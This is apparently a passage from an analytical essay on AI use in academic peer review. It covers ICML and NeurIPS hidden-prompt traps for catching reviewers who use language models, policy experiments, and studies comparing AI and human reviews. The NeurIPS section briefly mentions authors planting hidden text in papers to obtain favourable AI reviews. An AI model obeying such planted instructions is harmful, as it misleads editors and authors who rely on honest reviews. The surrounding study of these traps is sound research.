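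Agarwal and colleagues stress that they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. This fits the objections of principle, because the offence was breaking an agreement not to use a model, however good the review was.

The trap caught only careless reviewers, and its existence was public for almost the whole review period. The 506 reviewers it caught were just under 5% of the roughly 11,000 under the ban. In the survey, which left out the people ICML had caught, 22.5% of strict-policy respondents admitted using a model. If those respondents were typical, a rough calculation suggests that the trap caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the rule. They may not be typical, since ICML's top-rated reviewers were overrepresented in the survey. Some who admitted using a model may also have used it only for something minor, such as rewording a sentence,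 that would have left no trace.

The permissive policy was no easier to follow. Of the reviewers who said they were under it, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. For example, 24.2% had asked a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 14.8% had used one to identify strengths or weaknesses. Another 40.7% had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. Checking a proof could count as understanding the paper or as judging it, which may explain why many reviewers said they were unsure what was allowed.

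### The same trap at NeurIPS

NeurIPS put hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The organisers planned an experiment in which, for some papers, every reviewer would be allowed to use only a model provided by the conference, and for others, no model at all.

Some reviewers found the instructions and complained. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer, who had eight papers to review, saw some of the hidden text because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents. He assumed that the authors had planted it to get a favourable review, as some authors do, and initially rejected the first paper. He withdrew the objection when he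 found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online.

His case shows a risk that ICML's calculation of false positives leaves out. A reviewer who finds the trap can wrongly accuse an author, even if no innocent reviewer is ever caught by it. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was replying to everyone who reported the text and telling them not to penalise the papers, but this helps only if the reviewer reports it.

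Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. She thinks the trap may filter out some problematic cases but won't solve the larger problems of peer review. She also thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because their failures are the visible ones.

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, led the work there and shared the method with NeurIPS. He told The Transmitter that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in machine-written reviews without effort. He and Auer may both be right, since authors who receive such reviews have reason to want the trap even if a conscientious reviewer who finds one is understandably insulted.

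The phrases seem to be weaker evidence at NeurIPS than at ICML. The Transmitter quotes one, "The claims of the paper", that a person could easily write. The committee declined to discuss the details because that would make the measure less effective, so it is unclear what else it requires before acting against someone. NeurIPS has been willing to rely on a classifier when checking authors. It decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, after running Pangram's software on them and testing the software for false positives.

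### What the ban changed

ICML also ran a randomised experiment on its policies to test whether allowing reviewers to use models makes any difference to a paper, something that enforcing the policies can't show.

Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy and moved a random 10% of them to the strict policy.

| Average result | Strict policy (1,686 papers) | Permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
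|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chair's rating of reviews (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Scores, confidence and decisions were almost the same under both policies. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Half of that advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. The comparison is somewhat blurred because papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who were under the ban.

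A second comparison avoided this problem. The researchers took reviewers who had said that either policy was fine and randomly assigned 1,008 to the strict policy and 912 to the permissive one. They then looked at 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group. Reviews of the same paper were about 5.5% longer under the permissive policy, and the scores differed by 0.002 points. Area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally, so the small difference in quality from the first comparison may not be real.

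These results say a lot about the choice between two policies and much less about the effect of using a model, because many people under the ban used one anyway. Suppose that using a model raises a reviewer's score by $x$ points, and that the permissive policy increases the share of reviewers who use one by $d$. The average difference between the two policies is then

$$d \times x.$$

Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews in the strict group and 35.4% in the permissive group as human-written, which puts $d$ at about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing by 0.13 gives a range for $x$ of roughly half a point in either direction, which is a lot on a six-point scale. The survey answers, 91.5% under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the ban, imply a $d$ of 0.69, which would narrow the range for $x$ to about a tenth of a point in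 either direction. The true $d$ is probably between these two estimates, since Pangram can't detect a reviewer who used a model only to understand the paper, and the survey respondents were not a random sample.

The second comparison also left out reviewers with a firm preference. Those who strongly wanted to use a model might use it more heavily and be more influenced by it. Neither comparison measured whether the criticisms were correct.

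The results still help supporters of the ban, because they suggest that a conference can prohibit models without making reviews noticeably worse or changing which papers it accepts. They help people who want to relax the ban just as much, since the permissive policy did no visible harm. They won't change the mind of someone who thinks reviewers owe authors their own judgement, because two reviewers can give the same score when only one of them has read the paper.

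### The AI Review Lottery

An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), found that models did affect the outcome. It examined all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and used GPTZero, a commercial classifier, to find those that a model had probably helped to write. After correcting for GPTZero's false positives on reviews from before ChatGPT, it estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted.

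AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. The average gap rose to 0.45 points for papers that another human reviewer had given the lowest possible score.

To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had none. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews and the same scores from all but one reviewer. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted 8 could be paired with one whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than their matches. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 percentage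 points.

Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that better papers attract AI-assisted reviews, but not differences between the reviewers. Someone in a hurry may be more likely both to use a model and to give a safe, slightly generous score, which they would have given without the model. Russo Latona and colleagues acknowledge a version of this, in which people who used to write short, disengaged reviews now submit long, fluent ones of the same quality. GPTZero also couldn't show whether a model had formed the opinion or only polished the prose.

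ICML's experiment solves this problem because ICML randomly assigned each reviewer a policy. But it measures the effect of a rule that many people broke, whereas the ICLR study looks directly at reviews that a model seems to have helped write.

The two results are compatible. A difference of 0.14 points on ICLR's scale corresponds to roughly 0.08 on ICML's shorter one, which is within the range the ICML experiment allows for the effect of using a model, even with the larger estimate of $d$. The kind of use may also have changed. ICLR's reviewers used 2023 models, which may have been more lenient, and ICML told reviewers under its permissive policy not to ask a model for a verdict. Neither the 2024 study nor the 2026 experiment therefore settles whether models inflate scores today.

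The NeurIPS experiment could do better than both. If the same person reviews some papers with a model and some without, differences between reviewers matter much less, and a conference that provides the model can record who used it and how.

### Whether enforcement misses the real fault

Recht thinks the whole effort is misdirected. He argues that a conference of ICML's size can't review papers properly, with or without models. It approves a more or less random fifth or quarter of them as fit for a CV, he says, and everyone who attends knows it. Organisers respond to each failure with another rule, which makes reviewing more tedious and more mechanical. People then hand the tedious parts to models, which are best suited to mechanical work. Recht expects that next year reviewers will check for hidden text before they upload a paper, and otherwise carry on as before.

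He writes that ICML rejected 800 of 33,000 papers, but it rejected 497 of 24,661. "Random" is also too strong, at least for the similar process at NeurIPS, where two committees disagreed about a third less often than chance. But his main point doesn't depend on these details. Even if ICML had caught every reviewer who broke the ban, the remaining reviews would have been as inconsistent as they were before language models existed.

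The organisers do not appear to have answered Recht directly. In their statement about the rejections, which he quotes, they say that as the field changes, "the thing we must protect most actively is our trust in each other". This reasonably answers part of the criticism, because a promise not to use a model is worth keeping even in a flawed system, and authors who asked for human reviewers had a right to them. It doesn't answer the charge that the system gives people strong reasons to break the promise.

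Kim and colleagues, who include the program chairs, partly agree with him in a paper published in September. They conclude that rules about specific uses of models are hard to enforce, and that conferences may do better with clear guidance, rewards for good reviewing and a form on which reviewers can say how they used a model. They also suggest limiting the number of papers an author can submit. Recht wants something more drastic, and recalls the small committees that used to meet in person and discuss every paper.

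Respondents to the survey disagreed about what to do if a rule can't be enforced. A few would ban models completely, arguing that any permitted use tends to grow. Others would allow nearly everything and judge only the review, arguing that restrictions mainly punish honest people. Many of those who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use blamed their workload. If they are right, a conference that wants people to do the judging has to give each reviewer fewer papers, which requires either more qualified reviewers or fewer submissions.

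## Are the criticisms correct and important? What people find when they grade reviews

ICML's experiment compared the scores reviewers gave under two policies, but not the quality of their criticisms. To judge their quality, someone who knows the field has to read the paper and check each criticism. Kim and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied ICML, had 45 scientists do this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms by human and AI reviewers.

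### Three questions about each criticism

The scientists worked at 25 institutions, and about half were faculty members. Each graded papers in their own subfield. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and the journals had published the original reviewers' reports. Kim and colleagues took up to three of these reports per paper and divided them into separate criticisms. They then had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same early version of each manuscript.

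The models could read the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' sites so that the models couldn't look up the published articles or their reviews. The models may still have seen some of these in training, since the papers came out between 2020 and 2025.

The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

- Is it correct and clearly stated? A scientist with even a slight doubt had to mark it as incorrect and stop there.
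- If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not worth including?
- If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism passed in full only if it was correct, got the highest grade for significance and had enough evidence.

For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a paper from an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for using several values from simulations without publishing them, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the result. The scientist who graded this criticism agreed that the information was missing, which makes the criticism correct. But the scientist also called it irrelevant, because CERN keeps such details internal and nobody expects researchers to publish them. That suggests the lowest grade for significance, in which case the criticism isn't graded on evidence. In a field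 where researchers normally publish these values, the same criticism might have passed on every question, because GPT-5.2 quoted the relevant passage and explained why an outsider would need the numbers.

### Fewer correct criticisms, but more important ones

The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table compares these reviewers with the three models. The first four rows are averages over papers. The last row shows the study's totals divided by 109, the number of times a scientist graded a paper (27 of the papers had two graders).

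| | Best human | Worst human | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Significance if correct (0 to 2) | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Enough evidence | 92.2% | 89.7% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| Passed in full | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 50.2% |
| Number passed in full, per review | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

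The best human reviewers were right more often than any of the models, but the models' correct criticisms were more often important. For GPT-5.2, this more than made up for its extra mistakes. Overall, it led the best human reviewers by about 12 percentage points, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models were roughly level with the best human reviewers, and all three did better than the worst human reviewers.

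In the last row, however, the best human reviewer gave about five criticisms per paper that passed in full, while GPT-5.2 gave about half as many. A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect, but its reviews were so short that it made fewer incorrect criticisms in total (58 compared with 73). The scientists' opinions of whole reviews fall between these results. They considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases, compared with 32.1% for Claude and 30.3% for Gemini.

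The grades are noisy. When two scientists graded the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time about whether it was correct, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they marked nearly nine in ten criticisms as correct. They gave the same grade for significance only 59.9% of the time, and the models' lead comes mostly from the significance grades. Random differences between graders tend to cancel out over hundreds of criticisms, but a shared preference for, say, complaints about statistics would still skew the results.

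### The limit of five criticisms

Kim and colleagues told the models to list at most five criticisms per review, to include only major problems, and to put the most important first. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms. The human reviewers had no such limit and averaged 8.8, probably including some small corrections that authors welcome. Under this grading scheme, a correct note about a typo lowers a reviewer's pass rate, and only the models were told to omit such notes.

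According to Kim and colleagues, the limit made the test stricter for the models, and averaging by paper removes the effect of the unequal numbers. Averaging by paper does stop long reviews from dominating the totals, but it doesn't correct for selecting which criticisms to submit. If a reviewer writes ten criticisms and five pass in full, the pass rate is 50%, about the same as for the best human reviewers. If the same reviewer had submitted only the five that seemed most important, and four had passed, the rate would have been 80%. So GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewers may well come from the instructions rather than better judgement.

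Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a model is allowed to write more criticisms. They used PeerReview Bench, a benchmark of 78 papers on which a model does the grading, so that nobody has to repeat the 469 hours of work for every new AI reviewer. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that pass in full, and recall is the share of the good human criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. When they raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from 5 criticisms to 15, it wrote 7.4 per paper instead of 3.6. Precision stayed about the same (95.5% compared with 93.8%), and recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%.

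This suggests that the models' later criticisms are as good as their first five, but the model that grades them seems too lenient to confirm it. It passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had passed 60.0% of the criticisms in earlier reviews that GPT-5.2 wrote from the same prompt. Kim and colleagues had tested several models as graders and found that they agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time, but a grader that marked every criticism as correct would have agreed with them about 89% of the time.

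The benchmark also combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into a single score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

which is high only if both are high. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score of the twelve models under the five-criticism limit, at 50.9%, with a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 38.4%. Newer models from the same three developers did no better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than their predecessors, partly because they wrote fewer criticisms. Kim and colleagues conclude that a large gap to human reviewers remains. The recall figures don't really support this, because people don't repeat each other's points either.

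### What each reviewer adds

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same point. They counted two criticisms as the same if both were about the same part of the paper and objected to the same thing. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 has no error bars and another says that its colours are hard to tell apart, those count as different criticisms of the same figure.

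They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, far too many to do by hand, so GPT-5.4 compared them. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 87.1% of the matches and 96.8% of the non-matches. Kim and colleagues then used these rates to correct its results. If the model reports matches in a share $q$ of all pairs, the corrected share is

$$p = \frac{q + 0.968 - 1}{0.871 + 0.968 - 1}.$$

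The correction matters most where matches are rare. The corrected match rate for pairs of human reviewers is about 3%. Reversing the correction implies that GPT-5.4 reported matches in about 6% of those pairs, and that about half of those matches were false. The corrected rate for pairs of AI reviewers is about 21%, so AI reviewers repeated each other far more than human reviewers did.

The difference in length exaggerates this gap. Suppose two reviewers have two points in common. If each wrote four criticisms, the matches are 12.5% of the 16 possible pairs. If each wrote nine, they are only 2.5% of 81 pairs. At the average lengths in the study, a criticism in one AI review matches about 0.9 criticisms in another AI review (21% of 4.2), and a human criticism matches about 0.3 in another human review (3.4% of 8.8). By this rough calculation, models overlap with each other about three times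 as much as people do, rather than six or seven times. The prompt may explain some of the remaining gap, because all three models had to pick their most important points using the same ranked list of criteria.

*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* had no such limit, and its models did agree well with each other. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated research abstracts, and their ratings agreed only moderately with those of human experts. The ratings were much less reliable on subjective criteria.

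A single AI reviewer, however, overlaps with human reviewers about as much as they overlap with each other. An AI reviewer also made 27.1% of the criticisms a given person made, compared with 25.8% for another human reviewer. An editor who replaced one of three human reviewers with a model would therefore lose little variety in the criticisms.

These figures also show what models and people add to each other's reviews, whereas the survey at AAAI's 2026 conference could only collect opinions on this. No human reviewer had made 26.0% of the AI criticisms, and the scientists passed 48.1% of these in full. At 4.2 criticisms per review, an editor would get about one good new point from every two AI reviews. Three AI reviewers together still missed 41% of the human criticisms that passed in full. A higher limit on the number of criticisms would have narrowed that gap, since the three AI reviews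 contained only about 13. The models often looked at the right figure or method but objected to something else. They commented on the parts of the paper behind 83.0% of the human criticisms but made the same objection in only 46.3% of cases.

### What the models get wrong

The scientists could also write comments, and 260 of these described a weakness of the AI reviews. A little over half of those 260 were about three weaknesses, to which Kim and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect criticisms.

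**Ignorance of a field's conventions** was the subject of 54 comments, as in the objection about CERN's unpublished values. A specialist knows which details authors in the field normally publish, how large a sample they can realistically collect and which approximations they all accept. A model often applies a general standard of good science instead.

**Excessive demands** drew 46 comments. In these cases, the models treated a minor issue as serious or asked for work beyond the paper's scope.

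**Overlooking what the paper contains** accounted for 37. In a study of future air pollution in China, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the authors had not corrected for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine particles there. The bias is real, but the paper describes a correction for it over several lines, with an equation. Kim and colleagues blame the language models' limited memory. When a model has read more files than it can hold at once, the program replaces the earlier material with a summary, which loses details. A system could avoid many of these errors by searching the whole paper for anything it is about to call missing.

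Only the last weakness necessarily makes a criticism false. The models' objections about conventions were usually accurate, but the models wrongly treated them as important. A model could therefore make fewer incorrect criticisms than a person and still annoy authors with demands that no specialist would make.

The comments on strengths mostly praised the models for tedious work. The largest group, 45 of 132, concerned statistics and methods, and another 28 praised the models for inspecting the authors' code. In one physics paper, the main formula didn't clearly match the algorithm that was supposed to implement it. GPT-5.2 was the only reviewer to point this out, after comparing both with the code. The scientist who graded the review was impressed and admitted that they don't check code regularly, because it takes so much time.

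### Why other comparisons point different ways

In other studies, people have mostly graded whole reviews, and the results vary a lot. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, compared 41 AI reviews with 77 human reviews of the 40 cardiology manuscripts mentioned earlier. Two of the researchers first rewrote all the reviews in the same format, removing bullet points and other signs of machine writing. Two editors then scored the reviews from 0 to 2 in seven areas without knowing where they came from. AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and human reviews 11.4. AI reviews did significantly better in five areas according to the text, but in six according to the published table. The researchers didn't check how closely the two editors agreed.

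The same study compared recommendations with the journal's decisions. The AI reviews matched the decision for 67.5% of the papers and the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 71.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The journal had accepted half of the papers, so random guessing would match about 50%. All 40 papers have since been published somewhere, and the models ran in a mode that searches the web. The study describes no step to stop them from finding the published versions.

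AI reviews also did better in an early-stage study at the *BMJ*. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, which Alahdab, Franco and colleagues presented at the Peer Review Congress, compares 25 AI reviews with 10 human reviews of five papers. One editor graded them all from 1 to 5 on a standard questionnaire. AI reviews scored higher for identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 compared with 2.70) and for comments on the writing, tables and figures (3.72 compared with 1.80). With only five papers and one grader, these numbers could change a great deal. The researchers plan to extend the study to 200 papers at four journals and add a second editor.

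Human reviewers did better than ChatGPT in the *BMJ Open* comparison, and better than AI reviewers in one other study. *Can AI Replace Human Peer Reviewers?*, by Pichappan and Pichappan, reports that five experts graded reviews of 62 computing papers and gave human reviews an average of 3.98 and AI reviews 3.15. One of the four AI systems was ChatGPT 3.5, already old by then.

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and the social sciences. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro 45 of these papers and the guidelines the experts had received. Both the experts and the model rated each paper from 0 to 100. The model's ranking of the papers correlated with the experts' average at 0.52. An average of two ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so the researchers adjusted this to 0.44 to compare it with the correlation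 between individual experts, which was 0.43.

By that measure, GPT-5 Pro is about as good as one more expert, though the samples are small and the true correlation between experts could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66. The model did worse on the ratings themselves than on the ranking. The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.34 for the model and 0.57 between experts. GPT-5 Pro rated papers 6.4 points too high on average, and it gave papers that experts thought very good or very bad scores closer to the middle. Klotzbücher and colleagues also found that it raised nearly all of the experts' main concerns for some papers but missed important ones for others. A model judged whether the criticisms matched, and the researchers were still checking its judgments by hand.

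| Study | Papers | AI reviewer | What was compared | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 82, natural and health sciences | Three models with tools | Individual criticisms | Mixed |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | 40, cardiology | Models with web search | Whole reviews, recommendations | AI on quality, even on recommendations |
| Alahdab and colleagues | 5, medicine | Five models, one prompt | Whole reviews | AI |
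| *BMJ Open* | 119, medicine | ChatGPT | Points raised | People |
| Pichappan and Pichappan | 62, computing | Four systems, some old | Whole reviews | People |
| Klotzbücher and colleagues | 45, economics and social science | GPT-5 Pro, one prompt | Ratings of papers | About even |

The choice of model explains some of the variation. In Verma's test, four OpenAI models accepted nearly every paper, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. *All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026), the full account of that test, reports that the human reviewers recommended acceptance about as often as o3 and GPT-5 did. The conference accepted far fewer papers, presumably because space was limited. Anyone who tested only one of these models could have concluded either that AI reviewers are more lenient than people or that they are about equally lenient, depending on the model.

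Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because the *BMJ* study used models from 2024 and early 2025 and its results still favoured AI reviews. The graders' criteria probably matter more. The *BMJ* questionnaire covers the paper's organisation, its tables and the tone of the review. Models can easily say something useful about all of these, and a busy specialist may skip most of them. The former editors in King and Worthington's study, who also preferred AI reviews, judged whole reviews on criteria that favour broad coverage. When Kim and colleagues' graders checked individual criticisms, the models lost their advantage on correctness.

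The prompt and the tools matter too. A model given only a single prompt and a PDF can't find an error in the authors' code, and a model with no length limit will probably make more minor complaints. Differences between fields are harder to judge, because no two of these studies used the same models and the same measure in different fields. The comments about conventions suggest that models do worst where the rules are unwritten and specific to a field, but the *Nature* study has only a few papers in each specialty.

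Acceptance decisions are no better a measure here than they were for the systems discussed earlier. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares human and AI scores for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human reviews and reviews that looked machine-written. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. For papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures are 80% and 75%. Human scores predict the decisions better, but the area chairs had read the human reviews before deciding and may have given them more weight because they were human.

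### What sways the people who grade reviews

These comparisons all treat human grades as the standard. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested how reliable such grades are. They asked authors, reviewers and area chairs at NeurIPS 2022 to rate the conference's reviews, and received 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews.

For the experiment on length, the researchers made padded versions of ten reviews. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and spelled out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding new information. They then randomly gave 458 people who had not handled the papers either the original or the padded version.

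The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. A random rating of the padded version was higher than a random rating of the original about 64% of the time. The effect was largest for coverage, where padding added 0.83 points on a five-point scale even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. It was smallest for how well the reviewer had understood the paper, at 0.25 points. Area chairs, despite their experience, still scored the padded reviews 0.39 points higher.

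Authors had a stronger bias, toward reviews that favored their paper. After adjusting for the length and quality of the reviews, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance. This strengthens the doubt about AAAI's survey, where only the human reviews gave scores. People who rated the same review disagreed at rates of 28% to 32%, about the same as reviewers who score papers at NeurIPS.

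So grading reviews has much the same problems as reviewing papers, but the grades still have some value. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which reviewers received an invented manuscript with known flaws. Editors then graded the reviews and tended to give somewhat higher grades to those that reported more of the flaws.

Graders may also react to the idea that a model wrote the review. Livaudais and Iourovitski, in *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, had 73 people grade reviews from 0 to 5 in the summer of 2024. The reviews came from people, models, or people working with models. The researchers told half the graders that AI might be involved and asked them to spot the AI reviews. Those graders gave an average score of 3.0, and the others gave 3.7. That 0.7-point gap is larger than the gap between human reviews (3.3) and most reviews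 that people wrote with a model's help (3.5 to 4.2).

The lower grades could come from distrust of AI or from the task of looking for it, because people looking for signs of AI may read every review more critically. The published summary doesn't give separate results for human and AI reviews, so the warning may have lowered both equally, which wouldn't distort a comparison between them. When the graders tried to tell which reviews came from a model, their accuracy was 39%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

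The reviewers, in contrast, did better when they were told that AI might be used to improve their reviews. Livaudais and Iourovitski told this to half of the 60 human reviewers, whether or not it was true, and those reviewers' reports scored 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the others. Perhaps they made more effort because they expected a comparison. The researchers had developed one of the three AI tools they tested, and that tool did best, so an independent group should repeat the experiment.

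These biases could have affected Kim and colleagues' results in opposite directions. The grading form labelled which reviews came from models, and some graders may have been harder on those. But the models had instructions to write five to seven sentences about each passage they quoted, while human reviewers often made a point in two or three. Padding raised the grade for how well a review supported its claims by 0.31 points at NeurIPS, so the models' long explanations may have helped them on evidence and perhaps on significance. Correctness is probably the most reliable of the three results, at least for the AI reviews, because the graders agreed fairly well about which of the models' criticisms were wrong. They agreed much less about the human ones. A repeat of the study could remove most of these doubts by limiting people to five criticisms as well, rewriting every criticism to the same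 length and format, and hiding who wrote it.

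## Do AI reviewers find errors known to be there?

Human graders often disagree about which criticisms matter, and padding a review can raise its grade. Researchers can avoid much of this by injecting errors into papers, as Sakana AI and AAAI did in their tests. If someone changes "14 galaxies" to "140" in an abstract, the error is already known, so graders only have to judge whether the review mentions it.

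### What injected errors can test

Judging whether a review found a known error is much easier than grading the review. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the most detailed test of this kind, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues used panels of three language models as judges. The judges' votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when they decided whether a review had found a known error, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a general complaint about an unaltered paper was justified.

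However, injected errors test reviewers on only some kinds of flaw. An experimenter can break an equation with one edit, but can't easily make an original paper unoriginal or an important result trivial. In AAAI's SPECS benchmark, the errors of significance did poorly when people checked a sample. The test also covers only errors that somebody thought to inject. A language model usually writes them, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) warns that models may make the kinds of mistakes that other models easily notice.

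The original paper may also have errors that aren't on the list, so someone has to check each complaint about an unaltered copy to count false positives fairly.

### One paper, twelve errors

Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from 15 July 2026, none longer than 20 pages. Both dates are after the training cutoff of every model in the study. They kept a clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies with one error of each of four types. Citation errors misdescribe a cited work, numerical errors make the paper's numbers inconsistent, and mathematical errors change an equation. "General" errors range from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the rest of the paper.

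Each type of error appears once as subtle, once as clear and once as blatant. The order varies from paper to paper, and one possible schedule looks like this:

| | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | subtle | clear | blatant | subtle |
| Copy 2 | clear | blatant | subtle | clear |
| Copy 3 | blatant | subtle | clear | blatant |

One of the astrophysics papers calculates the light and neutrinos that decaying dark matter would produce in dwarf galaxies. Its errors include these four:

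- Numbers, blatant: the abstract gives 140 dwarf galaxies, while the text and a table still have 14.
- Citations, clear: the original credits earlier studies with useful limits on dark matter "for several leptonic channels", meaning for some of the ways in which it might annihilate. The altered version drops those words, so the claim now covers all of them.
- Mathematics, subtle: in the formula $\Omega^2 = 1 + 2\xi M\kappa^2\phi$, the 2 becomes a 4.
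- General, subtle: a reference to the concluding section prints as "section ?".

Under the schedule above, the first three would be in copy 2 and the broken reference in copy 1. A careful reader can catch the wrong number of galaxies from the paper alone, but has to know the earlier studies or look them up to be sure about the citation.

Twelve systems each reviewed all four versions of this paper, producing 48 reviews. The judges checked each review of an altered copy for the four errors in that copy. For the clean copy, a separate procedure collected the definite complaints and tested whether they were false. The 30 papers contain 357 errors in total instead of 360, because one had too few equations for the three mathematical errors.

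A model proposed the edits, and a program accepted an edit only if it changed the text, left the citation labels alone and the paper still compiled. These checks do not guarantee that every edit introduced a real error. Nguyen and colleagues checked by hand 40 errors from a similar process and judged 33 to be valid.

### What the twelve systems found

Six of the systems were a single call to a model. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers with a one-sentence prompt and again with a prompt of almost 6,000 words that spelled out what to check and how. Two more systems ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, with the same two prompts, and could also execute code and download papers. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, uses models from all three developers. The long prompt comes from Skepthical's instructions.

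The table shows what share of the injected errors each of these systems found, and what share of its complaints about clean copies were clearly false.

| System | Found, astrophysics | Found, machine learning | False, astrophysics | False, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
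| Claude, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

An author could use the other three systems today. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the first 15 pages, found 40.7% of the errors in astrophysics and was not included in the machine-learning test. Two small models trained for reviewing found at most 2.8% of the errors. One of them was trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, so it should have been well suited to machine-learning papers. It may have learned to imitate reviewers' writing without learning to check a paper for errors.

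The choice of model made the biggest difference. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5's error detection rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini's in both fields. The long prompt helped the weaker models most and hardly helped GPT-5.5 in astrophysics.

Most false-positive rates are below 10%, but a model's rate can rise even when it makes fewer false complaints. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 made 12 false complaints out of 131 (9.2%) with the short prompt and 9 out of 69 (13.0%) with the long one. These rates also leave out ambiguous cases. The scientists in the *Nature* study, who judged more strictly, rejected 14% to 18% of the models' criticisms.

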